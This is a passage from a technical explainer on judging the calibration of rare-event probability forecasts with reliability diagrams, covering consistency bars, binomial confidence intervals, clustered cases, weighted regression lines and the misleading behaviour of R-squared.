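The first step is included because a new set of forecasts would not put exactly the same number in each bin. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) separates this source of variation from the randomness of the outcomes. It also generalises the second step so that the outcomes can come from any assumed relation between forecast and true frequency, such as a true frequency of half the forecast. The bars then test that relation instead of calibration.

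For A's 100,000 forecasts, the simulation would give almost the same ranges as the table. With 1,000 forecasts, however, about 14% of the resamples would contain no forecast of 40%, leaving the top bin with no observed frequency. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function for the statistics language R, ignores such resamples when it calculates a bar. Its default is 500 repetitions, which leaves only 12 or 13 beyond each end of a 95% bar. A few thousand would be safer and would take little computing time.

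The example in *ReliabilityDiagram*, the documentation for the same function, shows how uninformative the bars are when data are scarce. It spreads 27 forecasts over ten bins. Six of the bins have one to three forecasts each, and their bars run from 0 to 1, so no outcome could have put those points outside the bars.

The bars can also be calculated without simulation. The number of events among cases with different probabilities follows the Poisson binomial distribution, whose variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases. Verkade (2023) used this distribution to calculate intervals in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*. If A's forecasts of 20% and 40% shared a bin, the variance would be 128 + 48 = 176, and the standard error 13.3 events around an expected 240. Treating all 1,000 cases as having the mean probability of 24% would give 13.5, so the simple binomial formula is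 usually close enough.

Bröcker and Smith also proposed drawing the diagram on probability paper, where the vertical axis shows how extreme each observed frequency is among those that calibrated forecasts would produce. On this axis the bars for A's lowest and highest bins are equally tall, so the lowest bin's range, which was 0.04 millimetres tall on the ordinary diagram, becomes readable.

### Confidence intervals around the point

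A confidence interval surrounds the observed frequency instead of the diagonal, and it gives the true frequencies that are compatible with the observed outcomes. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true frequency in 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise. Dimitriadis and colleagues liken a consistency band to a statistical test of calibration. Their CORP diagrams can have either kind of band. They simulate outcomes from the original forecasts for consistency bands and from the recalibrated forecasts for confidence bands.

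The textbook confidence interval puts the observed frequency into the standard error formula:

o ± 1.96 √(o(1 − o)/n)

This interval works badly for rare events. If a bin has no events, o is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the true frequency were certainly zero. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true value. For a true frequency of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which occur 15% of the time. Their interval ends at about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% for 591 cases and just below it for 592.

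The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the candidate value p instead of from o. It contains every p for which o lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. With X events, and κ = 1.96, its ends are

(X + κ²/2)/(n + κ²) ± (κ√n/(n + κ²)) √(o(1 − o) + κ²/(4n))

Another option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution without approximation and is often called exact. Its upper end is the p at which the chance of X or fewer events is 2.5%, and its lower end is the p at which the chance of X or more events is 2.5%.

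| Events in the bin | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 800 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.48% | 0% to 0.46% |
| 1 of 800 | −0.12% to 0.37% | 0.02% to 0.70% | 0.003% to 0.69% |
| 80 of 80,000 | 0.078% to 0.122% | 0.080% to 0.124% | 0.079% to 0.124% |

With 80 events the choice hardly matters. With one event, the textbook interval includes impossible negative frequencies, and its upper end is about half as high as the others. (The exact upper limit for an empty bin is about 3.7/n, not 3/n, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

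Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true value more than 95% of the time. They prefer several others, including Wilson's, but at very low frequencies Wilson's can miss the true value too often. When the expected number of events in a bin is about 0.18, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true value only 84% of the time, because its lower end is too high for samples with very few events. Brown and colleagues replace the lower end with 0.051/n for one event and 0.355/n for two. For one event in 800 cases, this lowers it from 0.02% to 0.006%.

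When all forecasts in a bin are equal, a consistency bar and a Wilson interval lead to the same conclusion. The forecast f lies inside the Wilson interval exactly when o lies within 1.96 standard errors of f, which is also the condition for the point to lie inside a bar calculated from the binomial formula. If only 50 of A's 200 forecasts of 40% had come true, the point at 25% would be below its bar, which starts at 33%, and the Wilson interval, from 19.5% to 31.4%, would not include 40%. The bar is easier to read when the only question is whether chance could explain the miss, but the interval better shows how large the error might be. Here it implies that the forecasts were too high by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.1.

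### When cases are not independent

All these calculations treat the cases as independent, but real cases often aren't. One storm can hit fifty neighbouring grid points, a heatwave can last several days, and a forecasting tournament may include five questions that all depend on the same election. Such cases tend to have the same outcome, so fifty of them carry much less information than fifty independent ones.

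Suppose a bin's cases come in clusters of m, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation r. Each case then adds m − 1 covariances to its own variance, and the variance of the number of events becomes

np(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)r)

If A's 200 forecasts of 40% covered 20 storms with ten grid points each, and r were 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times as large as for independent cases. The 95% range for the observed frequency would widen from 33–47% to 24–56%. An observed frequency of 25% would be more than four standard errors from the forecast if the cases were independent, but less than two with this correlation. Even a weak correlation can greatly widen the range in the low bins if the clusters are large. With 100 cases per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the range for A's lowest bin would be about 22 to 138 events instead of 62 to 98.

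Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, simulated 1,000 series of 400 time steps in which the forecasts were perfectly reliable but successive results were correlated. Bars calculated as if the cases were independent should have contained 90% of the points, but they contained 54% to 67% under one pattern of correlation and 45% to 60% under a stronger one. An analyst relying on those bars would often have judged reliable forecasts unreliable. Bars calculated from simulated series with a correlation similar to the original's contained 83% to 91%. They also applied this method to wind-power forecasts for western Denmark, where the largest of three data sets had the widest bars because its correlation was strongest.

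Pinson and colleagues studied forecasts of continuous quantities, where every case counts towards every point on the diagram. They suggest that independence may be an acceptable assumption for binary events, because the cases in a bin may be scattered over the whole period. Such scattering seems less likely for the high forecasts of a rare event, which tend to cluster on the few days when conditions are dangerous.

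Dependence can also make the bars too wide. In the conclave example, 100 cardinals each got a 1% chance and exactly one had to win, so the number of events could not vary, yet the binomial formula would give it a standard error of about 1. Questions about rival candidates are negatively correlated in this way, while questions about the same candidate in several states are usually positively correlated.

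A common way to account for dependence between cases is to resample them in whole blocks. The analyst divides the data into roughly independent blocks, such as all grid points over a run of several days or all questions about one election, and draws blocks at random with replacement until the new data set is about as large as the original. The analyst then rebins the data and recalculates the observed frequencies. Each block keeps its forecasts and outcomes together, which preserves the dependence within it. The confidence bands in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* come from 1,000 resamples by a circular version of this method, which joins the end of the record to its beginning so that every day is equally likely to appear.

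Block resampling uses the observed outcomes, so it gives confidence intervals around the points, not consistency bars. To judge calibration, the analyst can resample the difference o − f in each bin and check whether its interval includes zero.

The blocks must be longer than the dependence lasts, but there must also be enough of them. If A's 670 events came from only 12 storms of similar size, the relative error of the total would be about 1/√12, or 29%, not the 4% that 670 independent events would suggest. Resampling cannot make up for having so few storms. It also fails for a bin with no events, because every resample would have none either and the interval would again have no width. The 3/n rule still works there if n is the number of independent blocks. For 800 forecasts made on 80 days, with every forecast on a given day sharing one outcome, the upper limit would be 3/80, or 3.75%,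 ten times the limit for 800 independent cases.

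## How is the weighted line fitted, and what do its slope and intercept mean?

Bars and intervals assess a diagram one bin at a time. Many analysts also fit a straight line through the points, which reduces the whole diagram to a slope and an intercept. If the forecasts are calibrated, the line should be the diagonal, apart from chance. An unweighted fit would count A's 200 forecasts of 40% as heavily as the 80,000 forecasts of 0.1%, so the usual practice is to weight each bin by its number of forecasts, n. The weighted line o = a + bf is the one that minimises

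Σ n(o − a − bf)²

with the sum running over the bins. Its slope and intercept are

b = Σ n(f − f̄)(o − ō) / Σ n(f − f̄)²

a = ō − b f̄

where f̄ is the mean of all the forecasts and ō is the base rate. The second formula implies that the line always passes through the point (f̄, ō). For A, f̄ and ō are both 0.67%, and the top and bottom of the fraction are both 71.1, so b is 1 and a is 0.

Weighting by n treats every case equally. An ordinary regression on the 100,000 individual cases gives the same line if each outcome of 0 or 1 is paired with the mean forecast of its bin. This is because, as in the split of the Brier score, the squared distances of a bin's outcomes from the line add up to n times the squared distance of the bin's point from the line, plus a part that is the same for every line. The line a + bf is therefore the straight-line correction of the binned forecasts with the best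 Brier score on those data.

If the forecasts within a bin differ, a regression on the individual forecasts gives a slightly different line. For the forecaster whose errors cancelled in one wide bin, the slope is exactly 1 with ten equal-width bins and 1.03 on the individual forecasts.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Economists were fitting such lines to forecasts of quantities long before anyone applied them to seasonal climate forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, regressed actual values on predicted ones and tested the joint hypothesis that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. If that hypothesis is rejected, separate tests can show whether the forecasts are wrong on average or have the wrong slope. Their examples were annual American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963, such as national output and industrial production. All nine slopes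 were below 1, eight of them between 0.91 and 0.97. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the joint test to quarterly surveys of forecasters since 1968. The results were very unfavourable for inflation and generally much better for several other variables.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts. For probability forecasts, where the mean squared error is the Brier score, the split is

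BS = (f̄ − ō)² + (1 − b)² Var(f) + residual

where Var(f) is the variance of the forecasts. The first part comes from being wrong on average and the second from having the wrong slope. Suppose forecaster B gives every case twice A's probability, so that the five bins have forecasts of 0.2%, 2%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The observed frequencies are still 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%, so B's line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. The first part is 0.000045 and the second is 0.000711. Together they equal B's REL of 0.000756, because B's points lie exactly on a line. When the points scatter around the line, that scatter goes into the residual, and the first two parts are smaller than REL.

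Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts because the forecast is available before the outcome. For probabilities, a more basic reason to do so is that calibration concerns the average outcome among cases with a given forecast, which this regression estimates. The reverse regression estimates the average forecast among cases with a given outcome. A's mean forecast was 11.3% when the event happened and 0.6% when it didn't, so regressing A's individual forecasts on the outcomes gives a slope of 0.107. This slope measures discrimination, and comparing it with 1 would make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look badly miscalibrated.

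### What the two numbers mean

A slope below 1 means observed frequencies rise more slowly than the forecasts, so the forecasts are too spread out. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are too close together. A forecaster who halved all of A's probabilities would have a slope of 2. Which forecasts are too high also depends on the intercept. If b is not 1, the line crosses the diagonal at a forecast of a/(1 − b). When b is below 1, the line implies overforecasting above that point and underforecasting below it. B's line crosses at zero, so all of B's forecasts are too high.

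The crossing point can be misleading if only one bin is wrong. Suppose that 50 of A's 200 forecasts of 40% had come true, instead of 80, and every other bin was still exact. The slope would fall to 0.83 and the intercept would rise to 0.081%, putting the crossing point at about 0.5%. At a forecast of 0.1% the line would be at 0.165%, implying that the event happened 65% more often than forecast. Those forecasts were exactly right, and the line is too high there only because the error in the top bin tilted it.

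An intercept of 0.081% should be compared with the probabilities that the forecaster gave, because nearly any intercept looks negligible on an axis from 0 to 1 when the event is rare. Forecaster C gives 0.01% to the 80,000 cases in the lowest bin, where the event happens 0.1% of the time, and matches A everywhere else. C's line has a slope of 0.994 and an intercept of 0.076%. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, the line would start less than a tenth of a millimetre above the corner, but the intercept is 7.6 times the probability that C gave to 80% of the cases. At C's lowest forecast, the line is 8.5 times as high as the diagonal, close to the true O/E ratio of 10.

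The intercept isn't the average error either. The average error is

ō − f̄ = a + (b − 1) f̄

B's intercept is exactly 0, although B expects twice as many events as happen.

A slope below 1 can also come from a small ensemble, whose forecasts contain random error because they rest on few model runs. High forecasts are then too high more often than too low, and the line flattens even if the model itself is perfect. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, give the slope to expect from a perfectly reliable model with m runs:

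expected slope = 1 − mean of [p(1 − p)/(m − 1)] / Var(p)

Here p is the ensemble's forecast, so the calculation needs no observations. In a test on the European weather centre's ten-run forecasts of temperature four weeks ahead, the observed slope for weeks in the warmest third was 0.592 and the expected slope was 0.586. For the middle third, both were 0.128.

Rare events are vulnerable to this effect because their true probabilities vary little. If A's five probabilities were the true ones and an ensemble estimated them, the expected slope would be 0.54 with 10 runs and 0.86 with 50. Such an ensemble's probabilities are miscalibrated, so a user should still correct them, but the slope is not evidence of a fault in the model. Spaeth and Roberts also warn that a slope of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for perfect reliability.

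### Five categories for seasonal forecasts

In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) used the slope to grade forecasts. They were responding to a UK government report that asked how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5. An earlier version of the scale, in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Forecasts* (Palmer and Weisheimer, 2012), compared the slope with that of the no-skill line. The 2014 paper added rules based on the uncertainty of the slope.

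Weisheimer and Palmer studied the European weather centre's forecasts of temperature and rainfall in 21 land regions over 30 years. The events were seasons in the warmest, coldest, wettest or driest third of the record. They fitted the line with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. They then resampled the data with replacement 1,000 times, refitting the line each time, and used the middle 75% of the slopes as the uncertainty range.

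| Category | Description | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | The range includes 1 and lies entirely in the area of positive Brier skill |
| 4 | Still very useful for decision-making | The range starts at 0.5 or higher and does not include 1 |
| 3 | Marginally useful | The slope is significantly above 0, but the forecasts don't qualify for 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Not useful | The slope cannot be distinguished from 0 |
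| 1 | Dangerously useless | The slope is negative |

Temperature forecasts most often fell into category 4 and rainfall forecasts into category 3. Forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe were in category 1. The 75% range is narrow, so a calibrated system would miss category 5 about a quarter of the time because its range excluded 1 by chance.

These rules suit the events for which Weisheimer and Palmer designed them. Those events are defined to happen about a third of the time in both the forecasts and the observations. The line therefore always passes through the point where the forecast probability and the observed frequency are both one third. Its intercept is (1 − b)/3, where b is the slope, so the slope alone determines the line. This doesn't hold for an event with a fixed threshold, such as more than 100 millimetres of rain in a day. Weisheimer and Palmer note that the line could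 then have a slope of 1 and still be offset from the diagonal.

For a rare event, a small offset can be a large relative error. The 75% range for C's slope is about 0.94 to 1.05, so C would count as "perfect" by its slope even though its forecasts are ten times too low for 80% of the cases.

Europe's Copernicus Climate Change Service has since used the method in a draft quality assessment, *Reliability of seasonal forecasts* (Langvatn, 2024), to grade forecasts of unusually warm summer months in 26 regions, with 72 pairs of forecast and observation for each. Ten regions were rated perfect and 13 still very useful. The rules in the code differ somewhat from those of 2014. Category 5 requires a range that starts between 2/3 and 1 and ends between 1 and 3. Category 4 requires only a fitted slope of 0.5 or more, even if the range extends below 0.5. B's slope is exactly 0.5, so B would be "still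 very useful" under this rule but "marginally useful" under the original one.

Two other details of the code would matter more for a rare event. The code leaves out bins in which no event occurred, although these are valid points at height zero. They are usually at the low end, so omitting them tends to raise that end of the line and flatten the slope. The code also fits the main line at each bin's mean forecast but the resampled lines at the bin centres, so the uncertainty range belongs to a slightly different line. The difference may be small with five bins and an event that happens a third of the time, but for A, the centre of the lowest bin would be 10% and its mean forecast 0.43%.

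### Which bins decide the slope

A bin's influence on the slope depends on its size and on the squared distance of its forecast from the mean forecast. A's lowest bin is large but close to the mean, and its highest is small but far away.

| Forecast | Weight n | Share of Σ n(f − f̄)² | Weight n/(p(1 − p)) | Share with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 3.7% | 80,080,000 | 0.7% |
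| 1% | 15,000 | 0.2% | 1,515,000 | 17.9% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 10.5% | 84,200 | 30.8% |
| 20% | 800 | 42.0% | 5,000 | 30.3% |
| 40% | 200 | 43.5% | 833 | 20.4% |

With n as the weight, the two highest bins hold 1% of the forecasts but supply 86% of the weighted sum of squares, while the lowest bin holds 80% and supplies 4%. One extra event in the highest bin moves the slope 69 times as far as one extra event in the lowest. Sparse bins have less influence when both ends of the diagram are well filled. In Palmer and Weisheimer's example of warm sea temperatures in the central tropical Pacific, nearly all the forecasts were close to 0 or 1, so the two end bins determined the line and the sparse bins between them had little weight.

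The other set of weights in the table comes from the standard error of the observed frequency. If the relation is a straight line, least squares estimates it most precisely when each point is weighted by n/(p(1 − p)), the inverse of its variance. For an event that happens about a third of the time, choosing between these weights and n makes little difference, because p(1 − p) varies by less than a factor of three between forecasts of 10% and 90%. For A it varies by a factor of 240, so the lowest bin outweighs the highest by about 96,000 to 1 with inverse-variance weights, compared with 400 to 1 when the weight is n.

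The lowest bin's very large weight makes the line pass very close to that bin's point, and the other four bins then determine the slope, with much more equal shares than before. The standard error of A's slope falls from 0.050 to 0.039, and that of the intercept from 0.027% to 0.012%. Inverse-variance weights are therefore better for testing the intercept, where errors in low forecasts show up.

These weights have two drawbacks. First, the analyst has to choose a value for p. The observed frequency gives a bin without events zero variance and infinite weight. The forecast avoids this and is the right choice for testing calibration, but it gives C's lowest bin ten times the weight it should have. Second, the weights are wrong when cases are clustered, because n then overstates how much evidence the large bins contain.

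The second is that the line fits badly if the points do not lie on a straight line. Suppose that 300 of A's 15,000 forecasts of 1% came true instead of 150, and every other bin was exact. Weighting by n would give a slope of 1.007 and an intercept of 0.15%. Inverse-variance weights would give a slope of 1.20, and the line would reach 48% at a forecast of 40%, where the forecasts were exactly right. If instead only the 40% bin was wrong, and those forecasts came true 25% of the time, the slope would be 0.83 with n as the weight and 0.92 with inverse variances. In these examples, inverse-variance weighting is more sensitive to the error in the 1% bin, and weighting by n is more sensitive to the error in the 40% bin.

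Weights of n seem the better default for a line drawn on the diagram, because they need no assumption about p and minimize the same kind of squared error that the Brier score measures. Inverse-variance weights are better for a formal test that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. With either choice, refitting the line without the highest bin is a useful check. In the last example, this would bring the slope from 0.83 back to 1 and show that the error lay entirely in that bin's 200 forecasts.

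### A line through the origin

Some analysts force the line through the origin, on the grounds that a forecast of zero should mean no events. The fit then has only a slope:

b = Σ n f o / Σ n f²

This is a weighted average of the bins' O/E ratios, with weights n f². Because the forecast is squared, the low bins have almost no influence. A's lowest bin has 0.1% of the total weight, and its two highest together have 85%.

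Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, used such a line to check predictions of heart disease and stroke in a simulated cohort of 50,000 people, 4% of whom had an event within five years. They sorted the predicted risks into 20 equal-count bins and reported how far the slope was from 1. The distance was 0.065 for a model trained on the original records and 0.048 for one trained on artificial records from the best of four generators. When they repeated the check within five socioeconomic groups, the second model's distance rose to between 0.15 and 0.35. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the full cohort.

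Kuo and colleagues regress observed frequencies on predicted risks, so a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high, but they interpret it as underprediction. This doesn't affect their score, which treats slopes of 0.9 and 1.1 alike, but anyone who used their interpretation to correct the model would raise risks that are already too high.

For C, the slope through the origin is 1.0001, which gives no sign of the error. The ordinary weighted line gave some sign of it, because its intercept was 7.6 times C's lowest forecast. Fitting through the origin could still be useful for a forecaster such as B, whose probabilities are all wrong by the same factor.

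### A line on logarithmic axes

On logarithmic axes, the fitted relation is log o = a + b log f, and the slope and intercept have new meanings. If every forecast is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down without changing its slope. B's slope is therefore 1 on these axes, and the error appears in the intercept, which is the logarithm of 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the O/E ratio falls as the forecast rises. (The intercept belongs to a forecast of 100%, where log f is zero, so for a rare event it is usually an extrapolation.)

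| Forecaster | Slope of weighted line | Intercept of weighted line | Slope through the origin | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.994 | 0.076% | 1.0001 | 0.73 |

The variance of log o is roughly one divided by the number of events in the bin, so the slopes in the last column weight each bin by its observed events. A's lowest and highest bins, with 80 events each, then have equal weights. This weighting makes C's error clearly visible in its slope of 0.73. The line still describes C poorly, because at a forecast of 40% it gives 26%, while the observed frequency is 40%. The individual points are therefore needed to see which forecasts are wrong.

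The main difficulty is that bins without events, which a logarithmic diagram cannot show, drop out of the fit. This biases the line, because the low bins that remain are the ones that happened to have events. In the small data set with 800 forecasts of 0.1%, the lowest bin's observed frequency averages 0.18% when it has any events, nearly twice the forecast. This makes the low end of the line too high on average and tends to pull the slope below 1. Adding a small constant to every frequency keeps the empty bins, but the slope then depends on the constant. It is safer to merge bins until each has enough expected events, or to fit a curve directly to the individual outcomes, as logistic recalibration does.

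## What does the R-squared of the weighted line measure?

Analysts who fit a weighted line often quote its R-squared next to the slope and intercept, and a value near 1 looks like good news about calibration. The definition of this calibration R-squared is

R² = 1 − Σ n(o − a − bf)² / Σ n(o − ō)²

The numerator is the sum of the squared vertical distances of the points from the line, with each bin counted n times. The denominator is the same sum for distances from the base rate, so it equals N times RES. R-squared is therefore the share of the spread in observed frequencies that a straight line reproduces. Because a and b can take any values in the fit, the formula does not compare the points or the line with the diagonal.

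In the earlier example with one faulty bin, 50 of A's 40% forecasts come true instead of 80. R-squared is then 1 − 2.53/51.98 = 0.951.

### The three parts of REL

REL does measure how far the bins lie from the diagonal, and three steps connect it with R-squared. Below, f̄ and Var(f) are the mean and variance of the bins' forecasts, weighted by n, and e is a bin's vertical distance from the weighted line.

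The first step separates the average error from the rest:

f − o = (f̄ − ō) + [(f − f̄) − (o − ō)]

The square bracket averages zero over all cases, so squaring both sides and averaging leaves no cross term:

REL = (f̄ − ō)² + mean of [(f − f̄) − (o − ō)]²

The second step brings in the line. It passes through (f̄, ō), so o − ō = b(f − f̄) + e, and the bracket becomes (1 − b)(f − f̄) − e. Least squares chooses b so that e has no correlation with f. The cross term therefore vanishes again, and the mean square of the bracket is

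(1 − b)² Var(f) + mean of e²

In the third step, the mean of e² is the numerator of the fraction in R-squared, divided by N. By the definition of R-squared, that is (1 − R²) RES. Putting the pieces together gives

REL = (f̄ − ō)² + (1 − b)² Var(f) + (1 − R²) RES

The first part is the overall bias, the second comes from a slope other than 1, and the third is the scatter of the points around the fitted line. R-squared appears only in the third part. If R-squared is 1, that part is zero, but the other two can still be any size.

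In the faulty-bin example, REL is 0.000045, of which the slope contributes 0.000020, the scatter 0.000025 and the bias almost nothing. A single wrong bin therefore adds to both the slope and scatter terms, because it tilts the line and also lies off the tilted line.

R-squared is a ratio, so it depends on RES as well as on the scatter. A forecaster with the same scatter of 0.000025 but half as much RES would have an R-squared of 0.90 instead of 0.95. Two forecasters whose points lie equally far from their lines can therefore have different R-squared values because one discriminates better.

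### Shifting and rescaling the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster replaces every f with c + df, where c and d are constants and d is not zero. The line with slope b/d and intercept a − bc/d then has the same height at each bin as the old line did. The distances from the line and the observed frequencies stay the same, so R-squared does too. The table applies this to A's forecasts and adds the faulty bin for comparison.

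| Change to A's data | Slope b | Bias part | Slope part | Scatter part | REL | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every forecast 1 point higher | 1 | 0.000100 | 0 | 0 | 0.000100 | 1 |
| Every forecast halved | 2 | 0.000011 | 0.000178 | 0 | 0.000189 | 1 |
| 40% forecasts come true 25% of the time | 0.83 | under 0.000001 | 0.000020 | 0.000025 | 0.000045 | 0.951 |

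The last of the three faulty sets has by far the smallest REL and is the only one with an R-squared below 1. Forecaster B, who doubles every probability, also has an R-squared of exactly 1.

The constant d can be negative. If A misread the question and gave the probability that the event would not happen, the forecasts would run from 99.9% to 60%. The points would lie on a line with a slope of −1, so R-squared would still be 1, but REL would be 0.98. Weisheimer and Palmer put negative slopes in their lowest category, but R-squared does not depend on the sign of the slope.

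Hydrologists have had the same problem with models of river flow and climate. According to Legates and McCabe (1999), in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, measures based on correlation are insensitive to additive and proportional differences between predictions and observations, and oversensitive to extreme values. This oversensitivity also matters for rare events. Most of A's RES comes from the two highest bins, so R-squared mainly describes how well the line fits those bins, which hold 1,000 of the 100,000 forecasts.

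### Theil's split of forecast error

The three-part split of REL above comes from applying an older split of squared prediction error to the points of a reliability diagram, with f as the prediction and o as the outcome. McPhee and Walmsley, in *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models*, trace the older split to the economist Henri Theil in 1966. Mincer and Zarnowitz, whose version for the Brier score appeared in the previous section, also credit Theil.

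This decomposition has two versions, and textbooks and software don't always specify which one they use. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* presents both. Each starts with the squared bias. The first adds a "variance" part, the squared difference between the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, and a "covariance" part. The second adds a "regression" part, which is the slope part above, and a "disturbance" part, which is the scatter. Granger and Newbold argued for the second version in 1973, because even an optimal forecast should be expected to vary less than the outcome.

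Forecaster A shows why they were right. A's 100,000 forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.027, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.082. Under the first version, the squared difference of 0.0030 would make up 51% of A's Brier score, which would suggest that half of the error came from forecasts that vary too little. But A is calibrated, and making the forecasts more variable would only make them worse. Under the second version, the bias and regression parts are both zero, and the whole score is disturbance.

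Mincer and Zarnowitz reported R-squared only "for the sake of completeness and conventional usage", and said that it is not a generally useful measure of accuracy. One forecaster's predictions of American consumer spending for 1953 to 1963 had an R-squared of 0.995, but they averaged $287.6 billion while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion. Bias accounted for 76% of the mean squared error and the wrong slope for another 12%, so R-squared reflected only the remaining 12%.

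### R-squared on single outcomes

Fitting the line to the 100,000 individual outcomes gives the same a and b, but not the same R-squared. The line reproduces the same amount of variation, which is R² × RES per case, but the total variation of the individual outcomes is UNC. Therefore

single-outcome R² = calibration R² × RES / UNC

For A, this is 1 × 0.000711 / 0.006655 = 0.107. The same forecasts, outcomes and line have an R-squared of 1 on the diagram and 0.107 on the individual cases. The low value is not evidence against A's calibration, because most of the variation in single outcomes of a rare event is chance that no forecast probability could explain. No straight-line correction of these forecasts could raise the R-squared on the individual cases above 0.107.

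The single-outcome value has a clear meaning, which Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, worked out for weather forecasts. They split a skill score into a squared correlation, minus penalties for bias, and concluded that the squared correlation measures potential skill, not actual skill. For probability forecasts, where skill is 1 − BS/UNC, the split is

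skill = single-outcome R² − (1 − b)² Var(f) / UNC − (f̄ − ō)² / UNC

If forecaster A halved every forecast, the single-outcome R-squared would stay at 0.107 but the skill would fall to 0.078. Doubling the forecasts again would recover the lost skill. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, later used similar decompositions to separate the aspects of performance that these coefficients measure from those they do not.

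Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, express both the skill score and R-squared as (DSC − MCB)/UNC, where DSC and MCB are the counterparts of RES and REL. The formula gives the skill score when applied to the forecasts as issued, and the ordinary R-squared of the regression when applied to the fitted values a + bf. R-squared therefore measures the skill of corrected forecasts that the forecaster never issued, and the correction is fitted to the same outcomes used to evaluate them. The R-squared of a fitted line with an intercept cannot be negative, but the skill score can be, as it was in Gneiting and Resin's analysis of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts at four quarters ahead and beyond.

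### Why grouping raises R-squared

The gap between 0.107 and 1 is an example of a problem that sociologists know from Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate being Black with being illiterate among people aged ten and over. The correlation was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the percentages for the 48 states, and 0.946 across the percentages for nine large regions. The corresponding R-squared values are 0.04, 0.60 and 0.89, all from the same population.

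Robinson's explanation was an equation in which the correlation between group averages depends on the correlation among all individuals, the average correlation inside the groups, and how strongly each variable clusters by group. If every forecast in a bin is the same, there is no variation in the forecast inside the groups and that term drops out. What remains is

correlation of bin averages = correlation of single cases / √(RES/UNC)

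Squaring both sides gives the formula from the last subsection. Robinson also found that grouping can reverse the sign of a correlation. The correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was 0.118 among individuals and −0.526 among states. This reversal cannot happen on a reliability diagram if each bin holds a single forecast value, because the square root is positive, but it isn't ruled out when bins mix different forecasts.

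How much grouping raises R-squared depends on the size of the bins. Suppose an analyst splits A's five groups at random into smaller bins of m cases each. The forecasts and outcomes are the same as before, but chance now moves each observed frequency much further from its forecast. This adds about (UNC − RES)/m to the spread of the observed frequencies, so

R² ≈ RES / (RES + (UNC − RES)/m)

The R-squared is 0.107 with one case per bin (m = 1), about 0.54 with ten, and about 0.92 with a hundred. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes the one-case-per-bin limit for forecasts that all differ. If every case is its own bin, the observed frequency is the outcome, so RES equals UNC and REL equals the whole Brier score.

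Merging bins can also hide a real error. In the faulty-bin example, combining the 20% and 40% forecasts gives one bin of 1,000 cases with a mean forecast of 24% and an observed frequency of 21%. R-squared rises from 0.951 to 0.997 and REL falls from 0.000045 to 0.000009, although the 40% forecasts are as wrong as before.

### Few bins and few events

With only two bins, R-squared is 1 whenever the bins differ in both forecast and observed frequency, because a straight line passes through both points. R-squared would be 1 even if forecasts of 1% came true 3% of the time and forecasts of 50% came true 2% of the time.

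With more bins, some of this automatic fit remains. Suppose that K bins of equal size have the same true frequency, so that their observed frequencies differ only by chance. Once their mean is fixed, the K frequencies can vary in K − 1 independent ways, and the slope of the line accounts for one of them. Pure noise is on average equally large in each, so the average R-squared is

1/(K − 1)

If the true event rate is the same in every bin, R-squared still averages 0.50 with three bins, 0.25 with five and 0.11 with ten. With normally distributed noise, it exceeds 0.9 about 20% of the time with three bins, 5% with four and 1.4% with five. Bins of unequal size give about the same results if each has enough events, because weighting each bin by its number of forecasts offsets the larger errors of the small bins.

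The K that matters is the number of bins with forecasts in them. An analyst who divides the axis into ten equal bins may think of the diagram as having ten points, but A's forecasts fill only three of them. The adjusted R-squared that most regression software prints,

1 − (1 − R²)(K − 1)/(K − 2)

averages zero for pure noise. It corrects for the number of bins and nothing else, so a shifted or halved set of forecasts still scores 1.

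When there are few events, a calibrated forecaster can also get a low R-squared by chance. In the smaller data set of 1,000 forecasts, the top bin holds only two cases. Suppose the event rates in the other four bins matched their forecasts exactly. R-squared would then be 0.55 if neither of the two cases were an event, 0.99 if one were, and 0.83 if both were.

### R-squared for a line through the origin

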